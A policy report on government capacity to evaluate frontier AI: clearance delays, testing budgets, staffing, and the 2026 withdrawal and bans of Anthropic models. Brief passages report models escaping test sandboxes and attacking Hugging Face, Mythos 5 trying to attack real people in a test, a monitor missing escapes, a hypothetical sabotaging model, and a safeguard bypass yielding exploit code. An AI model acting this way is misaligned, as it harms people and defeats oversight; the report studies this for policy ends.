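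### How long clearances take

An agency can have a contract, an authorised service and a model on its classified network but still lack staff cleared to use it. Clearances are a separate barrier because they depend on investigators and officials who do not work on AI.

From January to March 2026, a Secret clearance took an average of 85 days across the federal government and a Top Secret clearance took 148, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. The targets are 40 and 75 days. The Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee vetting, published these figures in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) and projected almost no change for the following quarter.

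Employees of defence contractors wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with clearances, reported average waits of 197 days for a Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret, based on figures from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the vetting. These averages include the slowest cases, which accounts for part of the difference. The average Top Secret case took 20 days for paperwork, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, the decision based on the investigation.

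| Clearance | Time | How the government measures it |
|---|---|---|
| US Secret, government-wide | 85 days | Average of the fastest 90 percent |
| US Top Secret, government-wide | 148 days | Average of the fastest 90 percent |
| US Secret, defence contractors | 197 days | Average of all cases |
| US Top Secret, defence contractors | 243 days | Average of all cases |
| UK Security Check | 25 days | Target for 85 percent of cases |
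| UK Developed Vetting | 95 days | Target for 85 percent of cases |

In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found significant problems with the reliability of even the official American figures. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that 36 of the 42 statistics GAO sampled were wrong, a third of them by 20 percent or more. The agencies say they have since corrected their method, but Jones also found that the council had lowered one quarter's figure for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without explanation.

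All of these times are long compared with the pace of AI development. Suppose an agency had started a Top Secret clearance for a new analyst on February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic's staff first got Mythos Preview. At the government-wide average of 148 days, the clearance would have come through on July 22, six weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. At the contractor average, an outside auditor would have waited until October 25. Once cleared, though, both could start on the next model immediately.

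Britain seems to be faster. Its vetting agency aims to complete 85 percent of Security Checks, which most people handling secret material need, within 25 days. For Developed Vetting, which allows access to more sensitive material, it aims for 95 days. The agency's performance has varied greatly. According to the National Audit Office, only 15 percent of Security Checks met the target in September 2022, and only 7 percent of Developed Vetting cases did in April 2022.

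*United Kingdom Security Vetting* (Jarvis, 2025), a parliamentary answer, says that after a recovery programme the agency was meeting all its targets again by November 2025. Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, said the same in April 2026 in *Defence* (Jarvis, 2026), but declined to give detailed times because they could reveal how the safeguards work. Australia's vetting agency does publish its times, and its average for Negative Vetting 1, a mid-level clearance, rose from 53 days in the 2025–26 financial year to 70 days in the 12 months to late November 2026 (AGSVA, 2026). Outsiders could not detect a similar slowdown in Britain until the British agency missed a target.

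Comparable figures for the EU do not seem to be public. Clearances probably delay the AI Office less, because its staff can examine a model under the AI Act's confidentiality rules and its power to evaluate models does not depend on a classified test.

### Who is shut out when tests are classified

The NSA's test of hacking ability is classified, and so are many of the details that would help others use its results. People without clearances can't take part in the test or read its full findings. Those with clearances also need an official reason to see the material.

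Private auditors are the most obvious group excluded by clearance requirements. A METR researcher who has read Anthropic's internal records may know more about how a model behaves inside the company than anyone at the NSA. Without a clearance, the researcher can't compare that knowledge with the NSA's test results or point out a mistake in the test.

State regulators have a similar problem. From January 2027, New York could receive a developer's summary that describes a model's risk of enabling cyberattacks as manageable. The state could not check whether the NSA had reached a different conclusion, and it might not learn that the model was a covered frontier model.

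Foreign institutes can see classified US information only if the US government decides to share it. British testers hold British clearances, which do not entitle them to that information. UK AISI can test a model itself if the developer provides it, but it might not learn which tasks the Americans considered dangerous.

Classification can also keep results from the people who built the model. If the agencies share results with a developer, a few cleared employees might learn that the model can break into a particular kind of industrial system, but they couldn't pass the details to an uncleared engineer who designs the safeguards. The engineer would have to block a much broader set of requests or guess which ones matter.

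The exclusion extends to public debate. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the classified threshold as part of a wider shift that takes decisions about who may use frontier models out of open politics. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the public should not have to accept such results entirely on "institutional faith".

### What the controls protect against

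Oversight bodies hold information that many people would like to steal. It may include developers' trade secrets, details of unfixed software flaws, and logs from hospitals or banks. An analyst who pastes such material into a poorly protected AI service could expose it to the supplier's staff or to an intruder. CAISI and UK AISI also depend on companies' goodwill, and could lose access to future models after a serious leak.

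Security checks also make tampering less likely. If a foreign intelligence service altered a model or the system that runs it, an agency could receive subtly wrong analysis for months. Frontier models are also at risk of being copied. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means querying a model many times to train a copy of it. Government Executive reported that the June memorandum tells officials to work with companies against both distillation and theft.

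Cleared people and organisations still make mistakes. DCSA recorded 815 security violations at cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025, according to k4i's *815 Security Violations, 1,032 Open Vulnerabilities*, a blog post on the agency's data. Nearly 59 percent were spills of classified information onto unclassified systems. This suggests that systems need controls as well as people, since a cleared analyst in a hurry could paste classified information into an ordinary chatbot.

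FedRAMP reviews the cloud service a company sells to agencies, but not every environment where the company tests its models. OpenAI already had its Moderate authorisation when GPT-5.6 Sol and other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, said in July that he did not want companies that were careless about security "in the federal marketplace".

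FedRAMP's review takes about five weeks, and the approved service can then offer many models, so the delay seems reasonable for this protection. The clearance times are harder to justify. For contractors, the decision takes longer than the investigation, and much of that time is probably spent waiting for an official to start reviewing the file. More adjudicators could shorten the wait without making the check less thorough. Better paperwork would also help a little, because each application that investigators send back is delayed by 12.5 days on average.

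### Interim and shared clearances

Many people can start work before vetting is complete, once the government has made a preliminary decision based on quick checks such as fingerprints. In the spring of 2026, preliminary decisions took 24 days for the group of jobs that includes Top Secret positions and 11 days for the group that includes Secret ones. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), about 80 percent of vetted workers don't have to wait for the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. A preliminary decision lets someone start a job, but not necessarily its classified parts. Even if it allowed classified work, 24 days would use up most of the 30-day testing window under the June executive order.

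Contractors' employees can get temporary eligibility, previously called an interim clearance, which allows access to some classified material. Nobody publishes how long it takes to get. Jones explains that it generally lasts no more than a year and that holders cannot appeal if the government withdraws it. Only US citizens can get it, so it would not help British testers or an American auditor's foreign staff. Access to the most tightly held intelligence requires a separate decision.

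The rules also prevent auditors from getting staff cleared in advance. A contractor may request clearances only for the minimum number of people its work requires and may not build what the regulation calls a "cache" of cleared employees. A firm like METR therefore could not get 20 researchers cleared in case the NSA later needed them. An exception for approved AI evaluators would let the government build a pool of testers before it needed them, but it would also give more people access to secrets.

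Both the organisation and its staff need approval. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) aims to vet 90 percent of companies within 14 days of receiving a complete application and the rest within 30 days. Facilities are another expense, but small companies and universities can sometimes do secret and top-secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own facilities, according to the minutes of an industry advisory committee, NISPPAC (2026). An auditor with a handful of staff could benefit from the same arrangement.

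The fastest option is to use people who already have clearances. Within the Pentagon, moving a vetted worker to a new organisation takes up to two days. The June memorandum told officials to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, which could make more outside experts available this quickly if it cleared them before an emergency. Crowell & Moring notes that the memorandum does not explain how the reserve would work. The memorandum also suggests that the government help AI companies vet their staff, which could let more of the engineers who built a model see its test results.

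None of these options would do much to help state regulators, foreign institutes or the many auditors who will never work on classified contracts. These groups need results they can read without a clearance, such as the unclassified evaluations that CAISI published until officials halted them in June 2026.

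## Computing power and technical staff at oversight bodies

An agency can have cleared staff and permission to use a model and still learn little from it. Someone has to design the tests, run them many times and read what the model did, and each run costs money. Goyal and colleagues found that extra computing power can make up for shallow access in some audits. But few oversight bodies have much computing power to spare.

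### What a testing budget can buy

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. The cost of an evaluation is therefore roughly the number of runs times the tokens per run times the price per token. The example below uses an invented price of $10 per million tokens and an invented budget of $100,000. The last column shows the cost of 3,000 runs, which give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs in one in 1,000 runs.

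| Type of run | Tokens per run | Cost per run | Runs for $100,000 | Cost of 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 2,000 | $0.02 | 5 million | $60 |
| Long task by an agent | 10 million | $100 | 1,000 | $300,000 |
| Very long task by an agent | 100 million | $1,000 | 100 | $3 million |

The budget is more than enough for short questions, but it pays for only 100 very long tasks. Running those 100 tasks gives testers about a 10 percent chance of seeing the one-in-1,000 behaviour. They could rely on seeing a behaviour only if it occurs in at least 3 percent of runs. This budget covers a single scenario, so testing 20 would cost 20 times as much. The worst behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview was similarly rare and tended to appear in long sessions.

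Testers also have limited time. If each run takes a day and the developer allows four weeks, they need more than 100 runs going at once to finish 3,000. If a person then needs half an hour to check each record, checking them all takes 1,500 hours, or more than nine people working full time for four weeks.

Skilled testers can learn more from the same number of runs. IFP, a Washington think tank, explains that a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Testers therefore have to try different setups to see how much a model can do. They also have to check whether it found an answer by trying every possibility, and whether it failed because the question was flawed. An inexperienced team might conclude that a model can't break into a network when it only lacked a suitable tool.

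### Budgets, staff and computers

The table gives the latest figures for several oversight bodies, with one developer for comparison.

| Organisation | Funding or spending | Staff | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026; about $15 million with a loan | Less than a third of UK AISI's, mid-2026; exact number unclear | Unclear |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year (2025 or 2026) | More than 100 technical staff (2025 or 2026) | Priority access to a national programme worth over £1.5 billion |
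| EU AI Office | Unclear | More than 140 of all professions planned in 2024; technical staff unclear | Unclear |
| METR | Unclear | Six inside Anthropic, October 2026; total unclear | Unclear; partly credits from developers |
| OpenAI | $6.7 billion on research and development, first half of 2025 | Research staff unclear | Unclear |

The British figures come from an undated page on the AI Security Institute's own website. The page names an interim director who took office in September 2025 and had a successor a year later, so it was probably written between those dates.

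Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets differ because they count CAISI's money differently. ABC News counted only the annual appropriation and put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Unless the government has extended it, CAISI has had only its annual appropriation since October 1, 2026.

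At the rate The Information reported in 2025, OpenAI spent the equivalent of CAISI's annual appropriation about every six and a half hours. This comparison exaggerates CAISI's disadvantage, because much of a developer's money goes to training models, while evaluators only have to test them. Even so, a developer can run far more tests on its own model than any outside body can.

Britain's higher spending seems to have produced more visible results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since CAISI may have shared its findings confidentially with the government or developers.

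The £1.5 billion in the British row is the value of a computing programme that the institute shares with other users, so it is a poor measure of how much computing power the institute can use. One of the programme's machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, also provides computing time to startups backed by a government fund, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

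UK AISI also can't use a national supercomputer to run a model whose weights it doesn't have, though it could use one to study open-weight models or train a monitor. Closed models such as Mythos 5.2 normally run on servers that the developer chooses, so the institute needs money or developer credits to use them.

In a letter to congressional leaders in May, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that the US government lacks its own computers for frontier models. He cited one exception, the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran OpenAI's o3. He also wrote that new computing capacity takes much longer to install than new models take to arrive. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the government buying more computing capacity, but it is right about the delay. If a government orders chips only after it sees a new model, that model will probably have a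 successor by the time the chips are ready to run tests.

The federal government has funded computing for other agencies. Lehane's letter cites a *New York Times* report that the White House approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI. That is 900 times CAISI's annual appropriation, but it is for intelligence work, which does not include checking developers.

### How much CAISI would need

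CAISI has seventeen tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST, from testing models to analysing foreign competition. IFP estimated the annual cost of two versions of the center. A limited version, at $26 million, could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. An equipped version, at $84 million, could carry out all its tasks under the plan.

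Developing evaluations and standards is the largest item in the bigger budget, at $24.6 million, while monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations would cost $13.7 million. IFP sets computing at 8 percent of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million a year. At the invented prices above, that is slightly too little for two sets of 3,000 very long runs. The computing estimate may therefore be too low if most of the important tests involve long tasks.

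IFP also assumes that most tests will run for many years without major updates, so that engineers can move on to other work. This seems optimistic, since by August 2026 Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer showed improvements between its models.

The administration requested $27 million for CAISI and 34 new posts for AI work at NIST for fiscal 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so 34 of them would use about $12 million of the $16 million increase. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

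The same request would reduce NIST's main research account from $1,249 million to $729 million, mostly by removing one-off projects that Congress had added. IFP suggests that NIST could move money from this account to CAISI, but the cut would leave less to move. A House draft gave the account more money overall than the request did, but gave the laboratories slightly less (NIST, 2026).

Congress has not settled on a figure either. A bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed.

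IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match UK AISI's share of its government's budget. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs about the same in both countries. The range from $20 million to $100 million is more useful, and it is wide mainly because people disagree about how many tasks the center should take on.

### Pay, hiring and changes of leadership

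IFP's estimate uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. NIST can use special authorities to pay senior specialists more. But the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that federal pay tops out at around $250,000 and that private companies pay even average AI specialists several times as much.

Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told lawmakers at a hearing in July that CAISI would benefit from more resources. He wanted it to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", which would require more money (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

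Hiring rules also cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI can hire. Obernolte proposed lifting the cap but withdrew that amendment too. A separate bill would extend NIST's authority to hire such experts through 2035, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). There appears to be no public count of the people CAISI has hired through its special authorities.

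The rest of the government has few AI specialists to lend. Brookings found that between the start of 2025 and April 2026, federal agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The government also began cutting its workforce in early 2025, soon after a hiring drive for AI specialists. Recent recruits were the easiest to dismiss because many were still on probation, but it is not clear how many of the specialists left.

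Low pay has not kept every expert away. Transformer describes CAISI as widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. UK AISI's chief technology officer and chief scientist had also worked or led teams at leading developers. Such people could earn more elsewhere, so they presumably value the work and the influence it brings. If so, an institute that loses influence may find it harder to recruit even if its budget grows.

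CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of CAISI (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

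CAISI still had no permanent head in November. ABC News mentioned staff departures that month but did not say how many people had left or whether any had joined developers. A tester who joins an AI company leaves a vacancy and takes along knowledge of how the government tests models, which the company could use to prepare for the next evaluation. Recruiting from developers is also risky, because former employees may still own shares in the company they test or hope to return to it.

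### The Tech Force and the expert reserve

The US Tech Force is meant to relieve the shortage by bringing technologists into government for two years. The White House's June executive order gave the federal personnel office until August 1 to expand the programme's routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists. The order provides no money for this, so the expansion depends on available appropriations.

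By early December there appeared to be no public figures on how many people the expansion had brought in, or how many of them worked on testing AI. Recruits who defend government networks would be useful but would not necessarily add to CAISI's capacity. A two-year term is also short for classified work. A recruit who waited the average 148 days for a Top Secret clearance would spend a fifth of the term without one.

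There is no public sign that the AI National Security Strategic Reserve, the pool of outside experts planned in the June memorandum, has members or has taken part in an evaluation.

### Who pays for evaluations

Taxpayers fund CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office. Private evaluators depend on donations, contracts and help from developers. METR has said that it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free model access and computing credits.

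Free access to the model under test is easy to defend, because the developer's usual prices could make a thorough evaluation unaffordable, and the money would go to the company being tested. But credits also let the developer decide how much testing takes place. In the example above, cutting the credits from $300,000 to $30,000 would reduce the long runs from 3,000 to 300. The testers' chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 fault would fall from 95 percent to about 26 percent, without anyone interfering with their report.

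The risk to independence is greater when an evaluator uses free credits for its everyday work, such as writing software or analysing data about other companies, because it could lose its main tools after publishing a critical report. Even if the developer never threatens this, an evaluator with no other source of computing power has a reason to be careful about criticising it. Readers could judge the risk better if evaluators published the value of the credits, which company gave them and whether it could withdraw them.

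A levy would remove the developer's control over the money, because each large developer would pay into a public fund and a regulator would choose the evaluator and set its budget. American drug companies already pay fees that fund much of the government's review of new medicines. If five developers shared the cost of IFP's equipped CAISI, each would pay $16.8 million a year, about what OpenAI spent on research and development every 11 hours in early 2025. But a levy needs legislation, and companies would have a reason to lobby for a low rate.

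The EPIC Act, which Congress is considering, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. IFP supports it as a way to fund fellowships and partnerships. It is weaker than a levy because donations are voluntary, so a company unhappy with CAISI's findings could stop giving. IFP also mentions that other federal agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI, which would bring in money without making developers its customers.

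Assessors who already receive government money would avoid the problem. The Federation of American Scientists favours federally funded research centres partly because their agreements with the government restrict their outside work. These restrictions protect the centres from pressure by developers, but not by the agencies that sponsor them.

Public computing facilities can help evaluators who can't afford large experiments. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that began in 2024, gives American researchers access to computers and data, and the House Science Committee voted 29–0 in June to put it into law. The National Science Foundation is also setting up a centre to widen access to such resources (Kelley 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). Like Britain's supercomputers, these facilities are most useful for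 models that researchers can download.

Institutes can save more on closed models by pooling their tests. In the example above, two institutes with $100,000 each could divide up the scenarios and cover twice as many, or combine their runs on one scenario and detect behaviour that occurs in 1.5 percent of runs instead of 3 percent. UK AISI already publishes much of its testing software, including the tool Inspect, so others don't have to build their own. CAISI and UK AISI have also agreed to share research and testing, but the White House's "US first" request in September showed how easily politics can interrupt such cooperation. If a shared test is flawed, every institute that uses it will make the same mistake.

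### Whether better AI can make up for small teams

Software such as Inspect lets a few people run thousands of tests, and AI models can now do much of the reading of the resulting records. Suppose an AI reviewer checks the 3,000 records in the example, flags 90 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. People would then have to read about 63 records instead of 3,000, which would take roughly 31 hours instead of 1,500.

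An automated reviewer also needs computing power. If it read every token and cost as much per token as the model under test, the bill for 3,000 long runs would double to $600,000. A cheaper reviewer would reduce the cost but might miss more. Automation therefore helps most at a body that has money for computing but is short of staff, whereas CAISI is short of both staff and money for computing.

Organisations that have automated part of this work have had mixed results. Anthropic has far more computing power than any oversight body, yet its automated tests of Mythos Preview missed behaviour that its staff later saw in use. UK AISI's AI monitor caught nearly all the most complicated sandbox escapes but missed many in the weakest sandbox. It might have done better if it could have read the models' reasoning as well as their actions.

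UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If AI sped up CAISI's testers by less than a factor of two, which is roughly what Anthropic reported for its own research, CAISI would still get less done than UK AISI does now. UK AISI could also use the same tools to increase its lead.

Some of the work is also hard to hand over to AI. People have to decide which dangers to test for, negotiate with developers, and work out whether a surprising result comes from the model or from a mistake in the test. They also have to supervise the tests, as UK AISI found in July when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test. An institute that used AI to run ten times as many such tests would need better safeguards and people skilled enough to notice when those safeguards failed.

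## How agencies can lose access to a model they already use

When an agency uses a model through a cloud service, the model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the agency has no copy of it. If the developer closes the service, the agency loses access at once, even if it has a contract, a security authorisation and cleared staff. Another part of the government can also end access by ordering agencies to stop using a product or ordering the company to stop supplying it. Courts decide whether those orders stand, so a ruling can restore access or end it again.

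Two kinds of order affected Anthropic's government customers in 2026. In February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models from everyone.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, to the public. It released Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use Anthropic's models to defend software and networks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The researchers' report reached the government.

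An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both models under export controls. Anthropic needed a licence to provide them to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers that night. Its older models stayed available.

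The order was aimed at foreigners, but American agencies lost access too. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts learned on a Friday, apparently June 19, that they would lose Mythos 5. The agency's red teams, which attack government networks to find weaknesses, reportedly lost it because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. The NSA may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as covered frontier models, but another department's decision ended his staff's access to one of the strongest.

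Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, negotiated with Lutnick and other officials, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department did not disclose the number of partners or its criteria for choosing them, according to GovCon Wire.

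The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Many Glasswing members waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to the rest of the programme. Defense One later reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions affecting the NSA, but gave no date for restoring the analysts' access.

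Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several concessions. The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant" amount of computing power. If Anthropic keeps these promises, the dispute will have taken a working tool from agencies for a few weeks and given government testers more access than they had before.

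### The case for and against the withdrawal

The government's stated reason was that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This argument has some merit. Someone had found a bypass within three days of the launch, and officials could not know at first whether it would lead to worse ones. A pause of a few weeks does much less harm than a successful attack on a power grid.

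Anthropic replied that the evidence did not justify a recall. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the bypass as narrow, essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government could check these specific results. The company also says CAISI's researchers agreed that its safeguards were very strong. CAISI had stopped publishing its reviews by then, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of that judgement.

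Even if the bypass was serious, withdrawing Mythos 5 worked against the government's aim. Hospitals, banks and NSA red teams need a strong model to find their own weaknesses, and they lost one during the weeks when officials wanted defences to improve. Restricting only Fable 5, or exempting agencies and vetted defenders, would have let them keep using Mythos 5. The June 26 clearance had roughly this effect, but it came two weeks late.

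Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government may need power over dangerous releases but calls this use of it arbitrary. Officials had no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous, and they acted after customers had begun to rely on it. The administration's earlier fight with Anthropic also made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or punishing a company they disliked. RUSI's lesson for other countries is that the United States can cut off allied users of an American model overnight. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a clear and transparent process. Such a law could also require notice to agencies that use the model.

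### Which agencies could use Claude

The February ban affected many more agencies. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, also had his department designate the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

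The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records how quickly agencies complied. GSA, the central purchasing agency, suspended Anthropic's models on a shared government AI service the same day. Within about a week, the Treasury had removed Claude and the Department of Homeland Security had moved to block it with firewalls. Among regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to authorise a Claude model on February 28, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to make Claude inaccessible. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance, by contrast, had taken 18 months of vetting.

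Several offices of the Commerce Department also removed Anthropic's products in early March, although the department's CAISI had an agreement to test the company's unreleased models. A department can therefore test a company's newest model while some of its staff cannot use any of the company's models for their work.

Some agencies got exceptions. The NSA, though part of the Pentagon, obtained what Defense One calls "carveouts" with Anthropic. The court order cites news reports that the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos in the spring, while the White House budget office prepared rules for other agencies to use it. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs security agencies to drop uncooperative suppliers, also allows waivers of up to a year. The White House says agencies can use the waivers for testing, sharing intelligence on threats and other essential work.

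Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against the company. The results differ between civilian agencies and the Pentagon.

| Period in 2026 | Civilian agencies | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 27 | Could use Claude | Could use Claude within Anthropic's limits |
| February 27 to March 26 | Had to stop | Had six months to phase it out |
| March 26 to September 25 | Could use Claude again under an injunction | Could exclude Anthropic under the second law only |
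| Since September 25 | Can still use Claude | Can exclude Anthropic; an appeals court has upheld this |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that the ban was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Her ruling does not require any agency to resume using Claude, and agencies may still drop it for lawful reasons. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

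In Washington, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under the second law. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because Anthropic had been open about its restrictions, which in her view meant they were not a supply-chain risk under the law.

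On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the litigation ends, an agency that builds its work around Claude risks having to remove it again.

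### White House control of partner lists

Developers used to choose who could join their early-access programmes. In July 2026 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House had taken over this decision. According to The Next Web's account of the report, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval. One of CNBC's sources said the White House would control access through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for information about software flaws.

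The White House disputed this. An official told CNBC that companies' participation is "voluntary" and that the administration does not approve releases. Both accounts could be accurate if a company is free to stay out of the arrangement but needs approval for its partners once it joins. But after the June withdrawal, developers had good reason to think that refusing could hurt them.

An oversight body outside the federal government, such as a state regulator or private auditor, can now use a restricted model only if the developer offers it and the White House does not object. None of the reports explain whether an organisation can appeal a White House rejection, or whether the White House can revoke access that an organisation already has.

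### A ban on shut-offs by suppliers

Memorandum 11, signed a week before the June export controls, directs national security agencies to use contract terms or other means to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

The clause would not have prevented the June withdrawal, because the pressure came from the Commerce Department. The memorandum does not contain the broader phrase "no entity, commercial or otherwise", which appears in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum and might seem to include other departments. The memorandum also does not protect civilian regulators, states or private auditors.

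The clause is limited, but it addresses a real concern. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces uncertainty when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could act on a disagreement over these uses within minutes.

But a company sometimes has a good reason to switch off a model, such as discovering that it sabotages certain tasks. As The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out, the clause means a company could not withdraw a deployed model from the military on its own. An emergency exception would reduce the risk of a faulty model staying in use, but it would also give the company a way to justify a shut-off. The Council on Foreign Relations identifies contract termination as the backstop for enforcing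 the clause, but an agency that ends the contract loses the model it was trying to keep.

### Several suppliers

The memorandum also tells agencies to buy from more than one company. In June, an agency that already used GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos 5 could have continued most of its work. It would have lost only Mythos 5's advantages, mainly in finding and exploiting software flaws.

A second supplier need not cost much in fees, since GSA's latest deal with OpenAI has no minimum order. The larger burden is preparation, because staff have to test the second model on the agency's own tasks, learn its weaknesses and connect it to the agency's software before they need it. Otherwise a switch could take months, as replacing Claude in the Pentagon's Maven system might have.

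This remedy works well when one company fails or quarrels with the government, but less well when the government restricts several companies at once. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Agencies supplied by both companies still had older models but could not count on getting either company's newest one.

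### Copies on government machines

An agency with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the supplier cuts off its cloud service. In the California case, neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a copy of Claude once it is installed on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic also cannot read what users ask it. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them on those systems.

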